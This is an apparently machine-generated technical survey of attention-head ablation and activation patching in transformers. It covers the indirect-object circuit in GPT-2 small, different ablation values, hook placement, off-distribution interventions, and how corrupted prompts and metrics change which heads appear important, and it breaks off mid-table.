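# What ablating and patching attention heads shows about transformers: consistent findings and known limits

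## Attention heads and the experiments done on them

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in each attention layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. To find out which heads a model depends on for a given behaviour, researchers alter the output of one or a few heads while the model processes a prompt, then measure how its prediction changes. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts compute its answers. The meaning of a measured change depends on what the head computes and how its output joins the rest of the model.

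### What one head computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in one version of Llama. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns this sum into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

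Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from an MLP, a small feed-forward network. The MLP works on each position separately, so information about one word can reach another word's position only through attention.

A head does this in two stages. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To decide where to read, it takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at each available position; a large product means a strong match. The values supply the content that it then collects. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the operation as

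$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values at all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. If a head at the last position puts weight 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "store", it collects nine tenths of the value at "Mary" and one tenth of the value at "store". The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for training: dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. Models that predict the next token also mask the future, by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight is zero.

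The heads of a layer run in parallel, each with its own matrices. For a layer with input $X$ and $h$ heads,

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(X)=\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_h)\,W^{O},\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=\mathrm{Attention}(XW_i^{Q},XW_i^{K},XW_i^{V})$$

The model concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the resulting vector by $W^{O}$, the output projection. In the original transformer, each layer had eight heads, and each head produced 64 of the 512 numbers in that vector at each position.

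In this form the heads look entangled, because a single matrix handles all of their results at once. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that they are not. If one cuts $W^{O}$ into blocks, one for each head, the same product becomes a sum:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{head}_i\,W_i^{O}$$

An attention layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' contributions. Each head has its own share of the output projection and adds its own vector to the residual stream, so a single head can be removed. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each head's term by a switch $\xi_i$, equal to 1 if the head stays and 0 if it is removed. Setting one switch to 0 deletes that head's vector from the sum and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged, since heads in the same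 layer do not take one another's outputs as input. Later layers do take the altered stream as input, so their outputs can change.

Elhage and colleagues also concluded from the algebra that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its value matrix and output projection determine what it takes from those positions and what it writes. These can vary independently, so two heads may have the same attention pattern but write quite different things.

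Layer normalisation complicates the analysis. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned adjustment. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, each layer normalises its input, and the model normalises once more before the unembedding. The stream is still a plain sum, but each term's effect on the logits depends on the size of the whole sum, so deleting a large vector can slightly strengthen the influence of all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalisation as a simplification, because most of it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input.

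GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Researchers name a head by its layer and its index within that layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the last head is 11.11. Some write 9.6 as L9H6.

### From attention patterns to interventions

Attention patterns are easy to display, so researchers began by inspecting them. Vaswani and colleagues looked at the patterns of their own translation models, found that many heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence, and suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable. Researchers later disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction. The formulas give a reason for caution, because a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" shows where a head reads but not what it writes or whether any later component uses the result. Elhage and colleagues found an example in small models with two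 attention layers. Some heads in the second layer, which they called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. The patterns of these heads are informative, but the heads depend entirely on a first-layer head to find the right place. That head merely attends to the preceding token, and nobody who looked at its pattern alone would guess its role. Lincroft and colleagues draw the general distinction between observing a model, which shows what it represents, and intervening on it, which shows what it uses.

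### The indirect object task

Interventions need a behaviour with a clear right answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause is enough to solve the task. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, with names drawn at random from a list of 100 single-token names. They used each template with the first two names in either order, so that a model could not succeed by always picking the first or always the second.

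The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt means the model assigns "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and hardly any of the rest can have gone to the other name. The logit difference ignores the probability given to other words and measures only the choice between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour it for that reason. A component that raises the logits of all names equally, because the next word should be a name, does not change the difference. The measure also suits the architecture, because the logits are,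 apart from normalisation, a linear function of the residual stream. Each vector that a head adds to the stream therefore adds a definite positive or negative amount to the logit difference.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a head means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. The value may be zero, the head's average output over many prompts, its output on a randomly chosen prompt, or a constant that the researcher has optimised for the purpose. If the logit difference falls a long way, the model depends on the head, at least on these prompts and with this replacement. If the logit difference does not change, the rest of the model can work without the head, but the head may still have been contributing before it was ablated. Michel and colleagues therefore called such a head redundant "given the rest of the model".

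Activation patching also replaces the head's output, but with its output from a run on another prompt, one that the researcher has chosen to differ in a known respect. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the destination prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the destination prompt again, with the saved output in place of the head's own, and compare.

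Patching tests whether a head's output carries the information that changes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate its advantage over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on that prompt reflect many facts, including that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does damage if it matters for any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can detect.

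Wang and colleagues got a more specific result on the IOI task by replacing the outputs of four heads in layers 7 and 8 with those from a prompt in which the two people had exchanged roles, so that Mary gave the drink and John was to receive it. The rest of the model still worked from the original sentence. The mean logit difference went from 3.55, the baseline in that sample, to −3.16, so the model now gave the wrong name the higher logit, by nearly the original margin. Losing the information about who did what should only bring the difference close to zero, so the swapped outputs must have carried information that pointed to the other name. The experiment patched all four heads together, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

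The literature uses the terms "ablation" and "patching" loosely. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, describe ablation as replacing a component's value with a counterfactual one and note that this is sometimes called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda treat zero and mean ablation as types of patching, and list "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" among its other names. Ablation and patching work the same way, so readers can better tell what an experiment tested from the value that was put in and where it came from than from the label.

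### Total and direct effect

A head can affect the model's output in two ways. The vector it writes to the residual stream goes directly to the unembedding, and it also changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs that take it as input. The total effect of an intervention is the whole change in the model's output, and the direct effect is the part of that change that doesn't pass through later components.

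This example uses an invented model and ignores normalisation. Head A is in an early layer, and head B, in a later layer, depends partly on what A has written. The numbers are contributions to the logit difference.

| Run | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A ablated, B free to respond | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A ablated, B held at its intact output | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

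Ablating head A and running the rest of the model normally lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0, a total effect of 2.5. If the researcher ablates A but holds head B's output at its value in the intact model, the logit difference falls only to 2.5, so A's direct effect is 1.0 and the remaining 1.5 goes through B.

Ordinary ablation and patching measure a head's total effect. Measuring its direct effect requires holding later components fixed, and Wang and colleagues developed path patching to do this. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, path patching replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt and freezes all the other heads at their original values, while the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Wang and colleagues therefore count an influence that passes through an MLP as direct. A stricter definition would freeze the MLPs as well, and the two definitions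 can give different numbers for the same head.

The distinction between total and direct effects matters most for heads in the early and middle layers. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has only one MLP and the final normalisation between it and the logits, so its total and direct effects have little room to differ. The four heads in the role-swapping experiment act mainly by changing where later heads attend, so a ranking by direct effect alone would place them too low. The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. If B had raised its contribution from 2.0 to 2.8 when A was ablated, the total effect of ablating A would have been 0.2, compared with a direct effect of 1.0, and A would have looked nearly useless.

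Researchers studying attention heads first choose where in a head's computation to intervene and what to put there. For patching, they also choose a pair of prompts and the direction in which to copy between them. Both methods need a measure of the change. Researchers then intervene on heads one at a time or in growing sets, and compare the results with those from other heads given the same treatment, because removing almost any large enough group of heads does some harm. They examine the heads that stand out to find out what each one does. If several seem to work together, they propose a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the behaviour, and test whether it does so with everything else ablated. Heads that compensate for a missing one, or that make the right answer less likely, can distort the results at any of these stages and need separate checks. Finally, researchers test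 how far the finding holds on other prompts and in other models.

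## Removing one head: where to intervene and what to put in its place

The result of an ablation depends on where it intervenes and what value it substitutes, and intervening in the wrong place can leave the head's contribution intact.

### Before or after the output projection

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that runs whenever the computation reaches a given module and can change that module's input or output. In an attention layer, the two obvious places for a hook are before and after the output projection $W^O$. Before the projection, the heads' results lie side by side in one vector, with a separate slice for each head, while afterward every entry of the vector (or channel) can mix contributions from all the heads.

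Take a layer with two heads of width 1, so that each head's result is a single number. Head 1 writes along the direction (1, 1) and head 2 along (1, −1). If their results on some prompt are 2 and 3, the layer outputs

$$2\,(1,1)+3\,(1,-1)=(5,-1)$$

Removing head 1 means setting its result to 0 before the projection, which leaves (3, −3). A hook that instead zeroes channel 1 of the layer's output, as if that channel belonged to head 1, gives (0, −1). Changing head 1's result from 2 to −0.5 and head 2's from 3 to 0.5 would produce the same vector, so this hook effectively alters both heads instead of removing head 1. If the model's answer depended only on channel 2, a researcher using this hook would conclude that head 1 does nothing, although removing it changes that channel from −1 to −3.

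In GPT-2 small, mistakenly slicing out a head after the output projection instead of before it causes no error message. The 12 heads of width 64 fill a vector of 768 entries, and the residual stream also has 768, so a slice of the right size exists on both sides of the projection. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) reports that Qwen 3-4B has 32 heads of width 128, or 4,096 entries in all, but a residual stream of only 2,560. A hook on the output would run out of channels after head 19. If the code tolerates empty slices, heads 20 to 31 of every layer would then appear to have no effect.

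Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the mistake in an existing piece of ablation code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads with each hook over 100 such prompts and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under one hook included none of the top five under the other. Two random sets of five heads from 144 would also have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the wrong hook was about as good as random choice for finding the important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives did not overlap either.

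The effects measured with the two hooks differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). That is only about a sixth of the mean effect of the top five heads under the correct hook, 0.412 nats, though Huang calls the two comparable. The mean effect of randomly drawn heads, 0.029 nats, is a fairer comparison, and the difference between the hooks is more than twice as large. Huang compared the hooks on only one task and one model family, but the algebra holds for any transformer that combines its heads through an output projection. Nobody seems to have counted how many published head rankings contain the mistake.

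It is easy to test whether the hook removes only the chosen head. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes exactly that head's slice of the projection's input, that all other entries stay the same, and that removing the hook restores the original output. Because the projection is linear, another check is that subtracting the head's contribution, $\mathrm{head}_i W_i^O$, from the layer's output should give the same result as zeroing its slice.

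A hook placed even later, after the layer's output has joined the residual stream, also captures everything that earlier layers wrote. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) intervened at both sites in small attention-only transformers they had trained to continue number sequences. They ran the model on a sequence with some numbers corrupted and patched in activations from the intact sequence. At the corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect came from what the residual stream already carried into the layer, and little came from the attention output. A researcher who hooked only the stream would have credited the layer's heads with information that was there before the layer ran.

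### Shared keys, token positions and attention patterns

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, because a model generating text must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Wessel's three models all use it. Each layer has 8 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values in Gemma 2-2B, and 32 query heads and 8 sets in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

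When query heads share keys and values, it is unclear what "one head" means for an intervention on either. Overwriting one set of values in Llama 3.1-8B changes the input of four query heads at once. Each query head then uses its own attention pattern to take a weighted sum of the shared values, and the result has its own slice of the input to the output projection. Wessel therefore patches each query head's output just before the projection, which also avoids the mixing problem.

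The researcher also has to choose token positions. A head writes a vector at every position of the prompt, but it may be useful at only one of them. Wang and colleagues treat each pair of a head and a position as a separate unit, and the 26 heads in their IOI circuit account for only 1.1% of these pairs. Wessel studied prompts that teach a rule through short examples, and distinguished heads that matter at the third token of each example from heads that matter at the end of the prompt. A prompt without examples has no such third tokens, so there is nowhere to patch the first group of heads. Ablating a head at every position measures its effect across the whole prompt, and this can rank heads differently from ablating at a single position.

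Some researchers leave the head's output alone and replace its attention pattern with a uniform one, so that the head attends equally to every available position. This is sometimes called mean ablation, but it differs from replacing the output with its average over many prompts, because the head still collects values from the current prompt. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, if each word and the comma count as one. Under a uniform pattern, a head that simply copied whatever names it attended to would take 1/14 of its output from "Mary" and 2/14 from the two occurrences of "John", so it would push weakly towards the wrong answer. If its output were instead a fixed average, any preference between the names would not depend on the prompt. Replacing the pattern therefore tests whether it matters where the head attends, while ablating the output tests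 whether the output itself matters.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of which heads reasoning models acquire in their later training, use a notation that makes the choices easy to compare. Let $a_{h,t}(x)$ be the vector that head $h$ writes at position $t$ on prompt $x$. It splits into an average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the prompt:

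$$a_{h,t}(x)=\mu_{h,t}+\delta_{h,t}(x)$$

Zero ablation sets the whole vector to 0 and so removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a reference set of prompts $D$,

$$\tilde a_{h,t}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\,[a_{h,t}(x')]$$

which removes the deviation and keeps the average.

A head's average output can matter even when it carries no information about the prompt. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and a later neuron works normally as long as the value exceeds 3. Mean ablation sets the value to 5, so the neuron still works, but zero ablation sets it to 0 and the neuron fails. The model depended on the head to keep the value above 3, but did not use the difference between 4 and 6. Wang and colleagues objected to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation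 as an implicit bias term. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice, and used mean ablation instead.

Mean ablation preserves anything that all the prompts in the reference set have in common, so what it removes depends on the choice of prompts. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would erase which names appear but keep the information that one name appears twice, which helps the model rule that name out. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, like "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". These prompts have no single plausible recipient, and because none of them repeats a name, their average carries no signal of repetition.

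Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so an average over all templates would blur the grammar as well as the names. With a separate average for each template, the replacement for a head that normally writes a particular name still marks the next word as a name, without indicating which one. Averaging over arbitrary text would have removed the grammar too, and more heads would probably have seemed important to the task.

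Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one prompt drawn at random from the reference set:

$$\tilde a_{h,t}=a_{h,t}(x'),\qquad x'\sim D$$

The researcher repeats the run with outputs drawn from different prompts and averages the effect. Each replacement is unrelated to the current prompt, but it is a vector that the head does produce. By contrast, if a head writes one vector for "Mary" and another for "John", its average output over a hundred names may be a blend that it never writes on any prompt. But resampling also adds information from the other prompt. If that prompt was about Susan, the head now writes "Susan", and the rest of the model receives a wrong name in addition to losing the right one.

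For a head near the end of the model, mean and resample ablation can agree when researchers measure the logit difference but disagree when they measure the loss. If we ignore the last MLP and the final normalisation, the logits are linear in the head's output, so the logit difference averaged over many resampled values equals the logit difference under mean ablation with the same reference set. The usual training loss, minus the log-probability of the right token, is a convex function of the logits, so its average over resampled values is at least as high as its value under mean ablation.

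Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, also uses a constant, but searches for the one that does the least damage:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_{h\leftarrow a}(x))\big]$$

Here $f_{h\leftarrow a}$ is the model with head $h$'s output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the harm, for instance how far the predictions move from the intact model's. Since $a^*$ is the same for all prompts, it carries no information about any of them, and any remaining harm comes from losing that information. The harm is no greater than with zero or a single mean, because the search could have chosen either constant. It is also no greater than with values resampled independently of the prompt, because resampling averages the harm over many constants, and an average cannot be below the minimum. A mean that varies by template could do less harm, because it is not limited to a single constant.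 The method also takes more computation, since it needs a separate optimisation for each component, and $a^*$ depends on the prompts and the measure of harm.

| Ablation | Replacement | Removes | Preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the head's average output and all variation with the prompt | nothing |
| Mean | average over a reference set | variation within the reference set | whatever the reference prompts have in common |
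| Resample | output on a random reference prompt | the link to the current prompt | the normal range of the head's outputs |
| Optimal | the constant that does least harm | all variation with the prompt | a constant that suits the later components |

### Activations that the model does not normally produce

Researchers want to know how the model works on ordinary inputs, but each of these replacements can put it into an off-distribution state, one that no ordinary input produces. Huang, who used zero ablation throughout, acknowledges that no head had an output of exactly zero during training, so part of a measured effect could come from later layers receiving unusual input. Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean or resampled values, which would have shown how large that part is.

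*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce states outside a model's natural range, and whether this matters. In the paper's geometric example, the model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state, $(r,0)$, with the second coordinate of another, $(0,r)$, gives $(r,r)$, which lies at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps of this sort, some will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the coordinates vary independently of one another.

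The argument applies to resample ablation because the other heads still respond to the original prompt, even though each resampled output is natural for its own head. If two heads normally write about the same name and one now writes about Susan, the later layers may receive a sum of outputs that they never receive in a normal run.

Grant and colleagues then measured the distance between natural and altered states for three widely used interventions. The first adds the average difference between two classes of input to the model's state. The second replaces the state with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a combination of a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a rotation of the state so that each variable corresponds to a single direction, then swaps values along those directions. In all three cases, the altered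 states were further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues did not measure head ablation, so their results make it likely that ablating a head also produces divergent states, but don't show how far they diverge.

Divergence can be harmless. If the next computation multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv=0$, the result doesn't change. Divergence is dangerous when it activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. They built a tiny network that separates class A from class B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class-B inputs turned both into class A, as a successful intervention should. But for one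 of them, the score that produced the new answer came entirely from the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the output would have thought this confirmed a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

In another of Grant and colleagues' constructions, an intervention that looks harmless in some contexts changes the answer in others. They advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves the model's state and to test it in varied contexts. They had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and they argue that the same divergence can undermine one claim but not another.

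In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested possible detectors. Because a real model's hidden pathways are not known in advance, they planted some in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and by switching them off after an intervention, Liu and Chen could tell whether the answer had depended on them. They ran over 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, using two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" requires "are"), and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

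Measuring how far an altered state lies from the natural ones failed to detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored detectors by the probability that a success through a planted pathway looks more suspicious than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. On pronouns, the false successes therefore tended to lie closer to the natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger push.

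The paper's own detector, which looks further downstream, worked better. It holds each later MLP neuron within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations of neurons with natural ones recovered part of this drop in some models, but it was no better than chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

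In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes for any standard intervention relied on out-of-range neurons. None did when they replaced the whole state at one position with the state from another prompt. This is reassuring for patching and, by extension, for resampling, since both insert states that the model produces. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that worked through unnatural combinations of normal values. Together with the study by Grant and colleagues, this work shows that a wrong mechanism can produce a convincing result even when the altered state is close to natural ones. Neither study ablated heads, and how often this happens when a researcher removes a head is still unknown.

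Liu and Chen found that where planted pathways could visibly affect single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successes of DAS trained on the pronoun task went through those pathways. An optimiser follows the easiest route to its target, whether or not the model normally uses that route. Optimal ablation also relies on optimisation, to find the least harmful constant, and nothing keeps that constant near natural values. The constant could in principle restore the answer by an unnatural route and so make a useful head look dispensable.

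### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation remains common despite these objections, and it has practical advantages. Researchers don't have to design a reference set, and two laboratories that zero the same head carry out the same intervention. Zero ablation also suits engineers who want to know whether they can delete a head to make a model smaller. A mean or optimised value would work there too, because if the replacement is the same at every position, an engineer can merge it into the layer's bias and still delete the head.

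Park and colleagues make a more principled case. They studied how a group of heads affects a model's scores on mathematics problems, where the model writes a long solution before it answers. Prompts and solutions vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so there is no obvious reference set to average over. Within a single IOI template, a given position has the same grammatical role in every prompt, but the 300th token of one solution has no particular relation to the 300th token of another, so averaging over them preserves little useful information.

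In a pilot experiment, Park and colleagues mean-ablated two sets of five heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a separate average for each position. One set consisted of heads that had become active after the model's reasoning training, and the other of heads from the original base model. Ablating either set lowered the model's score on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) from about 60 to about 50. Because the two sets had such similar effects under mean ablation, Park and colleagues switched to zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a set is turned off completely.

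The pilot is weaker support than it may appear, because equal drops could mean either that mean ablation is too crude to distinguish the two groups or that the groups matter equally. Choosing a method because it separates the groups risks building the expected result into the experiment. Zero ablation also did not separate them consistently. In Park and colleagues' main results for the same model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest, the order was reversed, with a score of 26.6 after zeroing the reasoning heads and 30.0 after zeroing the base-model heads. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so that gap is about one problem.

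In the same study, zeroing a group of heads that Park and colleagues had identified on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to exactly 0 on all four tests. These heads might be indispensable to reasoning, or removing them might have left the model unable to write coherent text at all, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the TriviaQA heads raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0 to 50.0. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as an estimate of what the heads contribute in normal operation.

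Zeroing several heads can leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B prompts in which the last of three tokens should repeat the second, but left out the examples that would have taught the rule. Adding a vector that encoded the rule to the residual stream raised accuracy from 11% to 89%. With the vector in place, zeroing seven heads that normally supply the rule left accuracy at 89%, while zeroing nine heads that retrieve the answer cut it to 29%. Both interventions were at the same position. If zeros alone were enough to break the model, zeroing the seven heads should also have lowered accuracy.

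### When the methods disagree

Two ablations of the same head may give very different results without either being wrong, because each compares the intact model with a different alternative. If the hook is in the right place, researchers can learn something about the head from how the results differ.

The most common conflict is a large effect under zero ablation and a small one under mean ablation. The natural interpretation is that later components rely on the head's average output but make little use of how it varies on these prompts. The model depends on such a head to work normally, but the head is a poor candidate for the component that identifies who received the drink. A researcher should check the reference set before accepting this interpretation. If the average came from ordinary IOI prompts, the head may be supplying the signal that a name is repeated, which that average preserves.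 The researcher can test this by averaging over prompts with three unrelated names instead. If the effect now appears, the head carries information about repetition.

The reverse pattern, with a small effect under zero ablation and a large one under mean ablation, would suggest a head whose output is near zero except when some trigger occurs. Zero ablation barely changes such a head's usual output, while mean ablation inserts a weak version of the triggered output on every prompt. Mean ablation can therefore be more disruptive than zero ablation.

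When resampling a head's output does much more harm than replacing it with the mean, the variation in that output affects the model, but some of the harm may come from adding wrong information rather than removing right information. The metric is worth checking first, because the loss penalises resampling more heavily than the logit difference does. A small effect under optimal ablation but large effects under the other methods suggests that the model can perform well on these prompts with a fixed value from the head, and that the other methods supplied bad values. The evidence is stronger if the optimised constant lies within the range of the head's natural outputs, though experiments with planted pathways show that closeness to those outputs proves little.

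The evidence that a model uses prompt-specific information from a head is strongest when ablating the head has a large effect under all four methods. The optimised constant is the most demanding of these, because a large effect under it is the hardest to attribute to the replacement. Where no sensible reference set exists, as in open-ended reasoning, zero ablation may be the only option. Researchers should then claim only that removing the head's entire output worsens the model's performance on the tested tasks by the measured amount.

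## Choosing the prompts, the direction of patching and the measure

Activation patching usually compares a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, a matched version with the relevant information changed. The choice of prompts, the direction of copying and the measure can each change which heads appear to matter.

### What the two prompts share

As the Colosseum example showed, patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. If a head writes the same vector on both, copying that vector from one run to the other changes nothing, even if the model depends heavily on it.

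A language model's activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the two runs are identical at every position before the first token that differs. If an IOI pair differs only in the second "John", no patch at an earlier word can have any effect. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes patching the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, on a pair like this in GPT-2 small. The information that separates the prompts was at the second name in the early layers and moved to the last position around layers 7 and 8. Nanda points out that this shows where the information is, but not what the model computes from it.

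Researchers can corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in several ways:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the right answer is now "John", the second name instead of the first | the names in the first clause |
| John and Mary … Mary | the right answer is now "John" | the right answer is still the first name |
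| Alice and Bob … John | the names in the first clause, and no name repeats | the name in the second clause |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | every name, and no name repeats | the grammar |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried two of these on GPT-2 small, copying each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 helped to restore the right answer, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 worked against it. When they instead replaced both names in the first clause with random ones, head 9.9 again helped and heads 10.7 and 11.10 again worked against the answer, but the other heads that helped were 9.6 and 10.0.

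The roles Wang and colleagues assigned to these heads explain the difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are name movers, which attend to a name from the last position and copy it to the output. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the subject of the sentence. If the first clause contains Alice and Bob, restoring an S-inhibition head can at best steer the name movers to the right position, which holds "Alice", so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. Restoring a name mover does change it, because that head's saved output already carries "Mary". If Mary and John are both present, one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, so its effect can exceed that of most single name movers. A researcher who used only one of these corruptions would have missed either the S-inhibition heads or two of the three name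 movers.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting different tokens in turn. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes while exploring, since these narrow down what each component responds to, and a wide range of changes when testing a finished hypothesis. It also helps to run each pair both ways, using each prompt in turn as the clean one. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", compared with a typical logit difference of 3. This bias doesn't depend on the sentence, so it cancels when the researcher averages over both versions.

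### Adding noise or swapping tokens

A token swap needs a second prompt of the same length, with a suitable word in the same place. Some researchers avoid needing a second prompt by corrupting the clean one with random noise. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches. For Gaussian noise, they took random numbers scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings (starting vectors) and added them to the embeddings of the key tokens. For symmetric token replacement, they swapped the key tokens for similar ones, so the corrupted prompt was as ordinary as the clean one.

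On the IOI task they corrupted the second "John" with noise or by changing it to "Mary". They patched each head at all positions, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads. They repeated the analysis with three measures: the logit difference, the probability of the right name, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run.

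| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
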